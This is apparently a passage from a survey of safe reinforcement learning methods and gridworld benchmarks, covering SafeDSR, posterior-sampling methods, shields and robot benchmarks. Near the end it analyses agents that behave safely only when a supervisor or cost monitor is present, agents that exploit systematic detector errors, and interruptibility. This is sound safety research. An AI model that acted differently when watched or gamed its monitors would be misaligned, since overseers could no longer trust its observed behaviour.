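Satija and colleagues did not test any penalty or multiplier methods on the pit grid, but Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) tested several on a related task in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*. Their environment looks like a grid of cells with walls, but the agent's position is continuous and the length of each step varies randomly. The states therefore can't be listed, and the safe optimum is unknown.

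The new method, SafeDSR, separates where the agent will go from what it will find there. It learns M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. This is the successor representation, which resembles an occupancy measure with a chosen starting state and first action. The expected future cost is then:

K(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) c(s′)

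Using rewards instead of costs in the same sum gives the expected future return, Q(s, a). In the continuous environment, neural networks replace the table of visits with a list of learned features.

The agent picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λK(s, a). After each episode, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + 0.001 × (episode cost − budget))

For comparison, Girstl and colleagues built SafeDQN, which uses the same rule for λ but subtracts the penalty from the reward before learning. Its estimates therefore depend on λ, and the network has to relearn them whenever λ changes. In SafeDSR, a change in λ affects the choice of action immediately.

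The agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.01 per step, and each step in a hazardous cell costs 1. The cost budget is 5, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. Besides the two new methods, Girstl and colleagues ran 11 algorithms from OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning methods. Each trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds on maps with one, two and three rooms.

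The main measure is the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal with a cost of at most 5. The table compares this with the number of episodes in which the agent reached the goal regardless of cost. Both are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the runs.

| Algorithm | One room: safe / all | Two rooms: safe / all | Three rooms: safe / all |
|---|---|---|---|
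| SafeDSR | 3,792 / 6,714 | 2,138 / 3,491 | 682 / 1,324 |
| SafeDQN | 8,164 / 15,966 | 98 / 1,213 | 0 / 595 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,899 / 7,514 | 0 / 15 | 0 / 4 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,012 / 25,754 | 4 / 10,034 | 0 / 2,217 |

PPO-Lag and TRPO-PID are multiplier methods. TRPO-PID adjusts its multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the current excess cost, the excess accumulated so far and how fast the cost is changing.

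SafeDSR ranks only fourth on the one-room map, behind SafeDQN and both PID methods, but it is far ahead on the larger maps, where the other algorithms either exceed the budget or fail to reach the goal. PPO-Lag reaches the goal thousands of times on these maps but almost always goes over budget, and its cost on the two-room map is about 37 per episode at the end of training. TRPO-PID ends with a cost of 0 but, like the agent that stands still on the six-cell grid, doesn't reach the goal. Its return is −10, which is the return for 1,000 steps without success.

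The rule for λ can make an agent too cautious. Suppose an episode under SafeDSR's rule includes 18 steps in hazardous cells, which is 13 over budget. λ then rises by 0.013. After about 77 such episodes, λ reaches 1, and a single hazardous step cancels the whole reward for reaching the goal. An agent that hasn't yet found the safe route then has little reason to go near the hazards and look for it. Girstl and colleagues think SafeDSR and SafeDQN avoided this problem because they kept making 25% of their moves at random.

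The gap between those two more likely comes from how they learn, since they explore in the same way. SafeDQN did much better on the two-room map with more training, which suggests that it can solve the task but learns more slowly.

The comparison with the OmniSafe algorithms is less reliable because Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR for this work but ran the others with default settings. They acknowledge that the others might therefore underperform, but they found that neither training them five times as long nor delaying the multiplier in four of them made much difference. The 11 algorithms are also not independent tests. RCPO and TRPO-Lag, for example, have identical safe goal counts on all three maps.

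The measure also puts multiplier methods at a disadvantage because it applies the budget to every episode, while they are trained to meet it on average.

Girstl and colleagues write that SafeDSR keeps its average cost below 5 where the others fail, but their own figures for the three-room map show an interquartile mean of 5.8 at the end of training and an ordinary mean of 26.0 over all ten seeds. With a gap that large, at least one run must have ended far over budget. The interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance because it reduces the influence of outliers, but it also hides the most dangerous runs.

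### Moving the hazards

Girstl and colleagues designed SafeDSR mainly for environments where the hazards change. Suppose the hazard on the six-cell grid moves from the top middle cell to the bottom middle cell. The visit counts for the two routes stay the same, so the agent only has to update the cost of two cells to learn that the short route is now safe and the detour isn't. An agent that has learned only the total cost of each action would have to relearn those totals from new experience.

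Girstl and colleagues trained the agent around a diamond-shaped hazard and then replaced it with a larger square. They also tried an inverted diamond, which made nearly all the safe cells hazardous and the hazardous cells safe. The agent adapted in stages, first updating only its estimates of reward and cost, then λ, and finally the whole network, for another 100,000 updates.

With the square, the agent's paths moved away from the new hazard after the first stage. With the inverted diamond, the agent also found a way through, although the whole map had changed. Later stages did not always help. An agent that avoids an area throughout training learns little about it, and some agents got worse when the whole network was retrained. Agents did better if their feature network had already been trained on random observations from the whole map.

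This experiment compares versions of SafeDSR with each other, so it shows that the method can adapt but not that it adapts faster than other algorithms. The first stage is also limited because its visit counts describe the agent's old behaviour and become out of date once the agent takes new routes.

### Learning the map and then solving it

When the states can be listed, an agent can estimate the transition probabilities and solve the constrained problem exactly for its estimated model. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this with posterior sampling. Their algorithm, PSConRL, works in rounds:

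1. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state.
2. It draws one set of transition probabilities at random, favouring sets that fit the counts.
3. It finds the best policy within the budget for that model, using a linear programme.
4. It follows this policy until it has doubled its experience of some action in some state, or until the round has lasted slightly longer than the previous one.

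While the agent has little data, the sampled models differ widely, so it tries different routes. As the data accumulate, the models become more alike and the policy stabilizes. The agent never has to make random moves to explore.

When no policy meets the cost budget in the sampled model, PSConRL takes that model's shortest route to the state it has visited least. The group's 2023 version acted at random in this situation.

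Provodin and colleagues compare two algorithms on a two-state example. The agent earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in the first state. One action keeps it there, and the other moves it to the second state with 90% probability, but the agent doesn't know this probability. The budget is close to the lowest achievable average cost, so the constraint looks impossible to meet whenever the agent underestimates the probability. PSRL-CMDP, the earlier algorithm, then ignores the constraint and stays in the first state for the reward, so it learns nothing about the other action and keeps breaking the constraint. PSConRL tries the other action, learns the true probability and keeps its average cost near the budget.

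On the grids, Provodin and colleagues compared PSConRL with three algorithms based on optimism, which means acting as if uncertain quantities were favourable:

- C-UCRL is optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about costs.
- UCRL-CMDP looks for the most favourable transition probabilities compatible with the data.
- FHA is another optimistic method, with weaker requirements on the environment than UCRL-CMDP.

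The results for PSConRL and C-UCRL are averages over 50 runs on the 4×4 Marsrover grid and 30 runs on the 8×8 grid and Box. UCRL-CMDP and FHA were so slow that they ran only on the 4×4 grid, ten times each. The number of operations UCRL-CMDP needs grows as the eighth power of the number of states, so moving from 16 cells to 64 multiplies it by about 65,000.

PSConRL had the lowest regret on all three grids. On the two Marsrover grids, its violations were about as low as those of C-UCRL, the only one of the four algorithms designed to stay safe while learning. On Box, C-UCRL's regret grew almost in proportion to time, so it hardly improved. Provodin and colleagues suggest that cautious exploration may be impractical where exploring is expensive.

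C-UCRL's guarantee of no violations, however, requires the transition probabilities and one safe policy, and the algorithm was given neither in this test. To compare all the algorithms under the same conditions, Provodin and colleagues had it estimate the probabilities and explore with random actions. The comparison is fair for settings where the transition probabilities are unknown, but it doesn't show how C-UCRL performs in the setting it was designed for.

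Provodin and colleagues state that the positive-part violation, measured on the actual cost of each step, grows roughly as the square root of time. With costs of 0 or 1, even a safe optimal policy that uses its whole budget would break this bound, because its costly steps keep adding to the sum. The proof drops the positive part partway through, so it bounds the signed violation instead.

The bound applies only to runs above a minimum length, which depends on the slack in Slater's condition. Halving the slack multiplies that minimum by at least 16. A grid with a tight budget may therefore need far more training than the same grid with a loose one.

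### Blocking actions with a shield

The methods described so far let the agent discover dangers for itself. A shield is a separate component that computes the risk of each action in advance and blocks any whose risk exceeds a limit. The agent can then use any learning algorithm and explore freely among the remaining actions.

On Island Navigation, moves never slip, so a shield needs only the locations of the water cells. It could have kept Rainbow out of the water throughout its 455,000 random moves. On Conveyor Belt, the shield has to intervene while the agent is still close enough to save the vase. It therefore works backwards from the unsafe states to compute, for each action, the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve afterwards.

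On the six-cell grid with one slip in ten and no step limit, the risks at the start are:

| Action at the start | Lowest achievable risk of entering the hazard |
|---|---|
| down | 7.3% |
| up or left, against the wall | 10.2% |
| right, into the hazard | 90.6% |

With a limit of 8%, the only action the shield allows is the first move of the detour. A limit of 5% would block every action, so the designer has to raise the limit or let the agent take the least risky action anyway.

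Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole episode. With a limit of 15%, the shield lets the agent push upwards against the wall, because the risk of doing so is 10.2% if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. But the shield will allow the same action again at the next step. If the agent pushes upwards whenever it is at the start and otherwise follows the detour, it enters the hazard in about 53% of episodes, even though the shield allows every move.

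The shield can guarantee the limit for the whole episode by keeping a risk allowance and updating it like Brahmanage and Kumar's budget, but without the discount. After each move, the new allowance is the lowest achievable risk from the agent's new state plus whatever the move left unused.

Suppose the agent starts with an allowance of 15%. If it pushes upwards and stays where it is, the allowance falls to 12.0%. If the same thing happens again, it falls to 9.0%. Pushing upwards has a risk of 10.2%, so the shield now blocks it and the agent has to move down. The probability of an accident over the whole episode therefore stays at or below 15%, whatever the agent learns or tries.

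The probabilistic shielding method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also adds this kind of information to the state. They prove that the agent meets its safety limit during and after training, as long as the shield is given the part of the dynamics that affects safety. The shield doesn't need the rewards.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the shield's model. If the shield assumes one slip in 100 when the true rate is one in ten, it would compute a risk of about 0.7% for the detour and approve it under a 1% limit, but the agent would enter the hazard in 7.3% of episodes. Like any other learner, a shield that learns its model from experience can't guard against a danger it hasn't yet discovered.

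### Which findings recur

Agents that start training without knowing the hazards have accidents early on. This happened in 2017 to A2C and Rainbow, which had no safety mechanism, and in 2020 to Satija and colleagues' agents, which had one. The accidents result from the problem itself rather than from a weakness of one algorithm.

Agents with low costs often failed at the task. On the two- and three-room maps of Girstl and colleagues, several methods stayed within the budget by never reaching the goal, and the backward-value agent on the pit grid probably missed the goal more often than its rivals. In both studies, comparing costs alone would have ranked these agents too highly.

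The rankings of particular algorithms are much less stable. SafeDQN had the most safe arrivals with one room and almost none with three. C-UCRL was a reasonable choice on Marsrover and a poor one on Box. Testing on only one map would have hidden these differences.

Budgets could matter just as much, but none of these comparisons varied the budget on a fixed map. On the one-room map, PPO-Lag ended with a cost of about 18 per episode and a return of 0.9, compared with a return of 0.3 for SafeDSR. PPO-Lag counts as a failure with a budget of 5, but the same behaviour would have been within a budget of 20, with one of the highest returns in the study.

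It is also hard to tell how much of a method's performance comes from tuning. Satija and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates for all their estimators, which makes their comparison fairer than one between a tuned method and methods left at default settings. Similarly, SafeDSR's advantage over SafeDQN is more credible than its advantage over the OmniSafe algorithms, because SafeDSR and SafeDQN use the same exploration schedule and the same rule for the multiplier.

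## What a grid result says about larger systems

Grid results matter mainly for what they predict about larger systems, because nobody plans to deploy an agent in a gridworld. Leike and colleagues made a limited claim of this kind when they called their environments minimal safety checks. Their argument gives a reason to distrust an algorithm that fails, but no reason to trust one that passes.

### When a failure carries over

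A failure on a grid predicts a failure elsewhere if the same cause is present in both. A2C and Rainbow, for example, have no mechanism for using a safety signal such as the distance from the water. They would still lack one on a road with traffic, so the same failure is likely there. Other failures have causes specific to the experiment, such as an awkward map, a badly chosen learning rate or too little training.

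Experimenters can narrow down the cause by removing the costs and changing nothing else. Girstl and colleagues ran this control on their maps. The table gives the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal on the two-room map, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

| Algorithm | Without costs | With costs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 12,278 | 10,034 |
| TRPO-PID | 11,508 | 15 |
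| SafeDQN | 11,340 | 1,213 |
| SafeDSR | 9,317 | 3,491 |

TRPO-PID can navigate two rooms, so its failure comes from how it responds to costs. This finding is more informative than a low score alone, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm or its default settings caused the failure.

A single grid can also give the wrong impression of how safe a learning rule is. In the drink experiment, Sarsa was safer than Q-learning because it took its own random moves into account. The order reverses for safe interruptibility, the problem of building agents that neither seek nor avoid being switched off. Leike and colleagues report that when the operator interrupts an agent by overriding its actions, Q-learning is indifferent to the interruptions, but Sarsa has to be modified to be indifferent. Sarsa has this problem because it learns from the actions the agent actually takes, the same property that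 made it safer in the drink experiment.

### What a pass leaves untested

Leike and colleagues left some safety problems out of their 2017 suite, including interpretability, formal verification and problems with several agents, because they found these harder to express as gridworlds. An algorithm could pass every environment in the suite without facing any of these problems.

A grid also removes most of the work of perception. The agent receives its row and column, or something equivalent, and never has to find the hazard in an image. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the input type in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots. They trained four algorithms on three navigation tasks using sensor readings, small images from a camera on the robot, or images from an outside camera. Every algorithm earned less reward with the robot's camera than with sensor readings,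 and even less with the outside camera. The constrained algorithms gave up reward but still did not reliably stay within the budget. On the other five tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful from images, not even one that ignored costs.

Function approximation, which replaces a table of values with a neural network, raises a similar difficulty. SafeDSR predicts rewards and costs as weighted sums of learned features. Girstl and colleagues warn that such methods tend to perform poorly when observations are complex and no simple set of features is adequate. Their agent also chooses by comparing the values of four possible moves, which it can't do directly when an action is a continuous quantity such as the force on a joint. They leave the extension to continuous actions for future work, so SafeDSR can't yet run on a typical robot benchmark without changes.

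An agent might also behave well only because it can tell that somebody is checking. One environment in the 2017 suite, the absent supervisor, tests for this. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on a certain tile brings a punishment only when the supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues compare this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

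The same thing can happen with a cost budget. Suppose the monitor on the six-cell grid records costs in only half the episodes, the agent can see whether it is on, and the budget is 0. The best policy under the recorded costs takes the detour when the monitor is on and crosses the hazard when it is off. Its recorded cost is 0 and its average return is 7, but its true cost is 0.5 per episode, which tests with the monitor on would never reveal.

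### Labels that are always right

A cost budget limits only the harms that someone has already specified. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box. Its owner would have to think separately of telling it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into people. In their view, writing out all such constraints is labour-intensive, brittle and unlikely to generalise well. They acknowledge a related weakness in their own hidden scores, which they tailored to each environment and which may not suit other instances of the same problem.

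Even in a small grid, a cost function can omit something the original designers regarded as damage. The 2017 score for the box-pushing environment penalised a box left in a corner or against a continuous wall. MASA's port has a label for the wall case, but its default cost function counts only a box in a corner. An agent can therefore leave the box stuck against a wall at a cost of 0.

The second assumption is that the labels are accurate. On the six-cell grid with a budget of 0.25, suppose the detector misses one crossing in five at random. Each crossing then has an average recorded cost of 0.8, so an agent that uses its whole recorded budget crosses in about 31% of episodes and exceeds the true budget by a quarter. If the detector instead gives a false alarm in the bottom middle cell one time in ten, the detour has an average recorded cost of 0.1, and an agent with a budget of 0 can satisfy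 the constraint only by never reaching the goal.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones, because an agent will learn to exploit them. Suppose a detector misses only 1 of the 100 hazards on a large map, but that hazard lies on the best shortcut. An agent trained with that detector will take the shortcut in every episode. A test on a grid with perfect labels can't reveal this behaviour.

Larger simulators can also assume an accurate cost signal. In CRAX, the program that moves the robots also computes the costs, so an agent that sees only camera images still receives accurate costs during training.

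In real applications, the cost label often stands in for the actual danger. In Brahmanage and Kumar's ship navigation task, the cost is 1 when the agent's ship comes within 555 metres of another vessel. The human captains in the recorded data had such encounters at a rate of 30% and still reached their destinations every time. Limiting close encounters may well reduce the risk of collision, but encounter rate and collision risk are different quantities. A grid where the agent is either in lava or beside it doesn't reproduce this difference, because the label marks the danger itself.

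### Do rankings carry over?

If grid results predicted which algorithms work best on larger tasks, researchers could use them to save compute when choosing an algorithm. Testing this requires running the same algorithms on both grids and larger tasks. None of the three 2026 papers that might seem to provide such a test really does so.

Girstl and colleagues used only their room maps. Even there, the order changed with the number of rooms.

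*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) tests three algorithms on a grid and on CarGoal, a driving task from the robot benchmark Safety-Gymnasium. The paper's own method, Q-SCC, learns two policies at different speeds. The faster one is trained to keep the agent in the safe set for as long as possible, and the slower one to finish the task at low cost. The other two algorithms, RCRL and RESPO, are also designed to avoid unsafe states altogether. With 100 random seeds, Q-SCC had the highest probability of reaching the goal and no violations in either environment, while RCRL and RESPO both had high violation probabilities.

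The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two environments have nearly the same map. The grid has 5×5 cells, with the start in the middle of one edge, the goal in the middle of the opposite edge and three unsafe cells between them. For CarGoal, Lin and colleagues reduced the simulator to 5×5 positions with the same start and goal, and removed the same three positions. Adding four headings and two speeds gives 169 safe states, compared with 22 on the grid. Each decision begins from one of these exact states, so small steering errors can't build up as they would in a real car.

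Both environments also give the agent a safety mode, called Shield, which keeps it in place whenever a move would lead into a hazard. On the grid, using Shield lowers the chance that the chosen move succeeds from 70% to 60%. An agent that always uses Shield can't have an accident, so to stay safe, the algorithms had to learn when to turn on a built-in mechanism. That is a reasonable test of Q-SCC's faster policy, but most robots have no such mode.

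The convergence proof doesn't carry over to the larger task either. It assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other under every policy. This holds on the grid but not in CarGoal, as Lin and colleagues point out, so the good result there is purely empirical.

Brahmanage and Kumar ran the rival algorithms only on much larger tasks. On the grid, they compared budget-conditioned reachability with the exact optimum and with an agent that ignores costs. The grid version used a known map and a linear programme, so it tested the rule for updating the budget and involved no learning. The version for larger tasks, BCRL, learns from a fixed set of recorded journeys because it can't use trial and error with real ships. Its training data include only actions that fit the remaining budget, which makes the agent likely to choose such actions but doesn't guarantee it. The proof that the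 expected cost stays within the budget requires the agent to choose such actions every time.

BCRL's average cost was within budget on all 38 robot and driving tasks, and on 16 of them it also had the highest reward among the safe methods. Each average combines results from three budgets, and those results vary widely. On one task, the average cost was 0.79 times the budget with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been well over budget.

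The methods rank differently on the ship task than on the nine driving tasks in that set. The table lists the four methods tested on both. Driving costs are shown as multiples of the budget, and higher driving rewards are better.

| Method | Driving reward | Driving cost | Ships: reached destination | Ships: close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.74 | 1.24 | 23% | 17% |
| BCRL | 0.69 | 0.81 | 88% | 26% |
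| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.54 | 73% | 23% |
| CCAC | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0% | 11% |

LSPC earns the highest reward in driving but ranks third with ships. BCRL reaches the destination most often but also has the most close encounters of the four. Since the ranking changes even between two large tasks, a grid result could hardly predict it for both. The ship results are also limited because the other vessels replay their recorded paths and don't react to the agent.

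CCAC has the lowest cost on both kinds of task but achieves almost nothing on either, much like the agent that stands still on the six-cell grid.

### The same algorithms in rooms and on robots

PPO-Lag, PPO-PID (a close relative of TRPO-PID) and P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the budget, were all run on the room maps of Girstl and colleagues and also appear in CRAX. This overlap allows a more direct comparison across papers. The room figures are again averages over the middle half of the runs, for one, two and three rooms. CRAX has eight tasks with three levels of difficulty each, for a total of 24 settings.

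| Algorithm | Rooms: cost, with a budget of 5 | Rooms: return | CRAX: settings within budget | CRAX: settings with the best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 18.0, 36.7, 39.3 | 0.9, 0.7, −1.0 | 23 of 24 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | 4.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.7, −10, −10 | 19 of 24 | 1 |
| P3O | 0, 0, 0 | −5.6, −10, −10 | 17 of 24 | 8 |

The order of the methods in the rooms is almost exactly reversed on the robots. PPO-Lag exceeds the budget on every room map but is the most reliably safe method on the robots, where it earns little reward. P3O incurs no cost in the rooms because it makes little progress there. On the robots, it has the best safe reward more often than any other method, but it exceeds the budget in seven settings.

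The two studies differ in more than the environment. The robots had a budget of 25 and trained for 500 million steps, a thousand times as long as the agents in the rooms. Girstl and colleagues used default settings for these algorithms, whereas Tomilin and colleagues tuned them. Settings alone can change how algorithms rank. On Point Push, a task in which a robot pushes a block to a goal, reducing the limit on the size of PPO's updates from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of all three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them ahead of FOCOPS. Because of these differences, the reversal in the table is only weak evidence that grid results are misleading. It is still good evidence that nobody should choose an algorithm for a robot from a table of grid scores.

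A fixed penalty that works on one map can be too small on another, and this lesson from the six-cell grid did hold up on the robots. The CRAX method that subtracts the cost from the reward stayed within the budget on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lag, which adjusts its penalty during training, did so on seven, eight and eight. The mechanism worked out by hand on the grid predicted this contrast better than any ranking of algorithms did.

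### What physical simulators add

Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark, is the standard collection of constrained tasks for simulated robots. It succeeded Safety Gym and covers navigation around hazards and walking under a speed limit. CRAX reuses several of its tasks and adds others. In one, a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling. In another, a spider-like robot must walk while keeping certain legs off the ground, and each level forbids one more leg.

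These tasks test whether an agent can control a body well enough to carry out a safe plan, a problem that has no counterpart on a grid. An agent that has located a hazard exactly may still stumble into it. The costs can also be more finely graded. When a walking robot steps into a hazardous patch, the cost grows with how far the foot goes in.

The drawback of larger simulators is the computation they need. Tomilin and colleagues report that their full evaluation took two weeks on a single graphics processor, and that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. When a simulator is slow, researchers are tempted to run each algorithm only a few times. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times and found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% above and below the average score after two runs, 40% after three and 22% after five. On two tasks, the interval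 was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first few runs happened to give similar scores. Grids are fast enough to make 100 runs practical.

### Judging an agent without the safe optimum

CRAX's simulated robots have continuous positions and speeds, so nobody can list their states and solve for the best safe policy. Tomilin and colleagues instead use unconstrained PPO as a reference. Its reward roughly indicates what an agent can earn when safety doesn't matter, but it isn't an upper limit, because PPO may be badly trained.

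The highest reward among the safe methods is a lower bound on the best reward possible within the budget. If a safe method earns 60 and PPO earns 100, the safe optimum is at least 60 and perhaps not much more than 100, but the results don't narrow it further. This makes PPO-Lag's low rewards hard to interpret. PPO-Lag is clearly too conservative when another method earns more within the same budget, but when it has the highest safe reward, it could be close to optimal or far from it.

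A reader can still recover part of the useful range of budgets from the published results. In all 24 settings, at least one method stayed under the budget of 25, so it was always achievable. PPO, which ignores costs, also stayed under it in three settings and had the best safe reward in two of them. In those three settings the budget did not restrict what PPO had learned, so staying within it is weak evidence of how well a method handles constraints. On a grid, an experimenter could find this out before training by solving two ordinary MDPs.

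The reduced version of CarGoal suggests a compromise. With 169 safe states and eight combinations of direction and safety mode, a linear programme for it would have about 1,350 unknowns and could be solved easily. Because the table is small, Lin and colleagues can already calculate the probabilities of success and violation exactly instead of estimating them from test runs. A researcher could also compute the best safe policy for the table, then run it in the full simulator, where, unlike in the table, positions fall between the 25 centres and steering errors accumulate. The drop in performance would measure how much the table leaves out.
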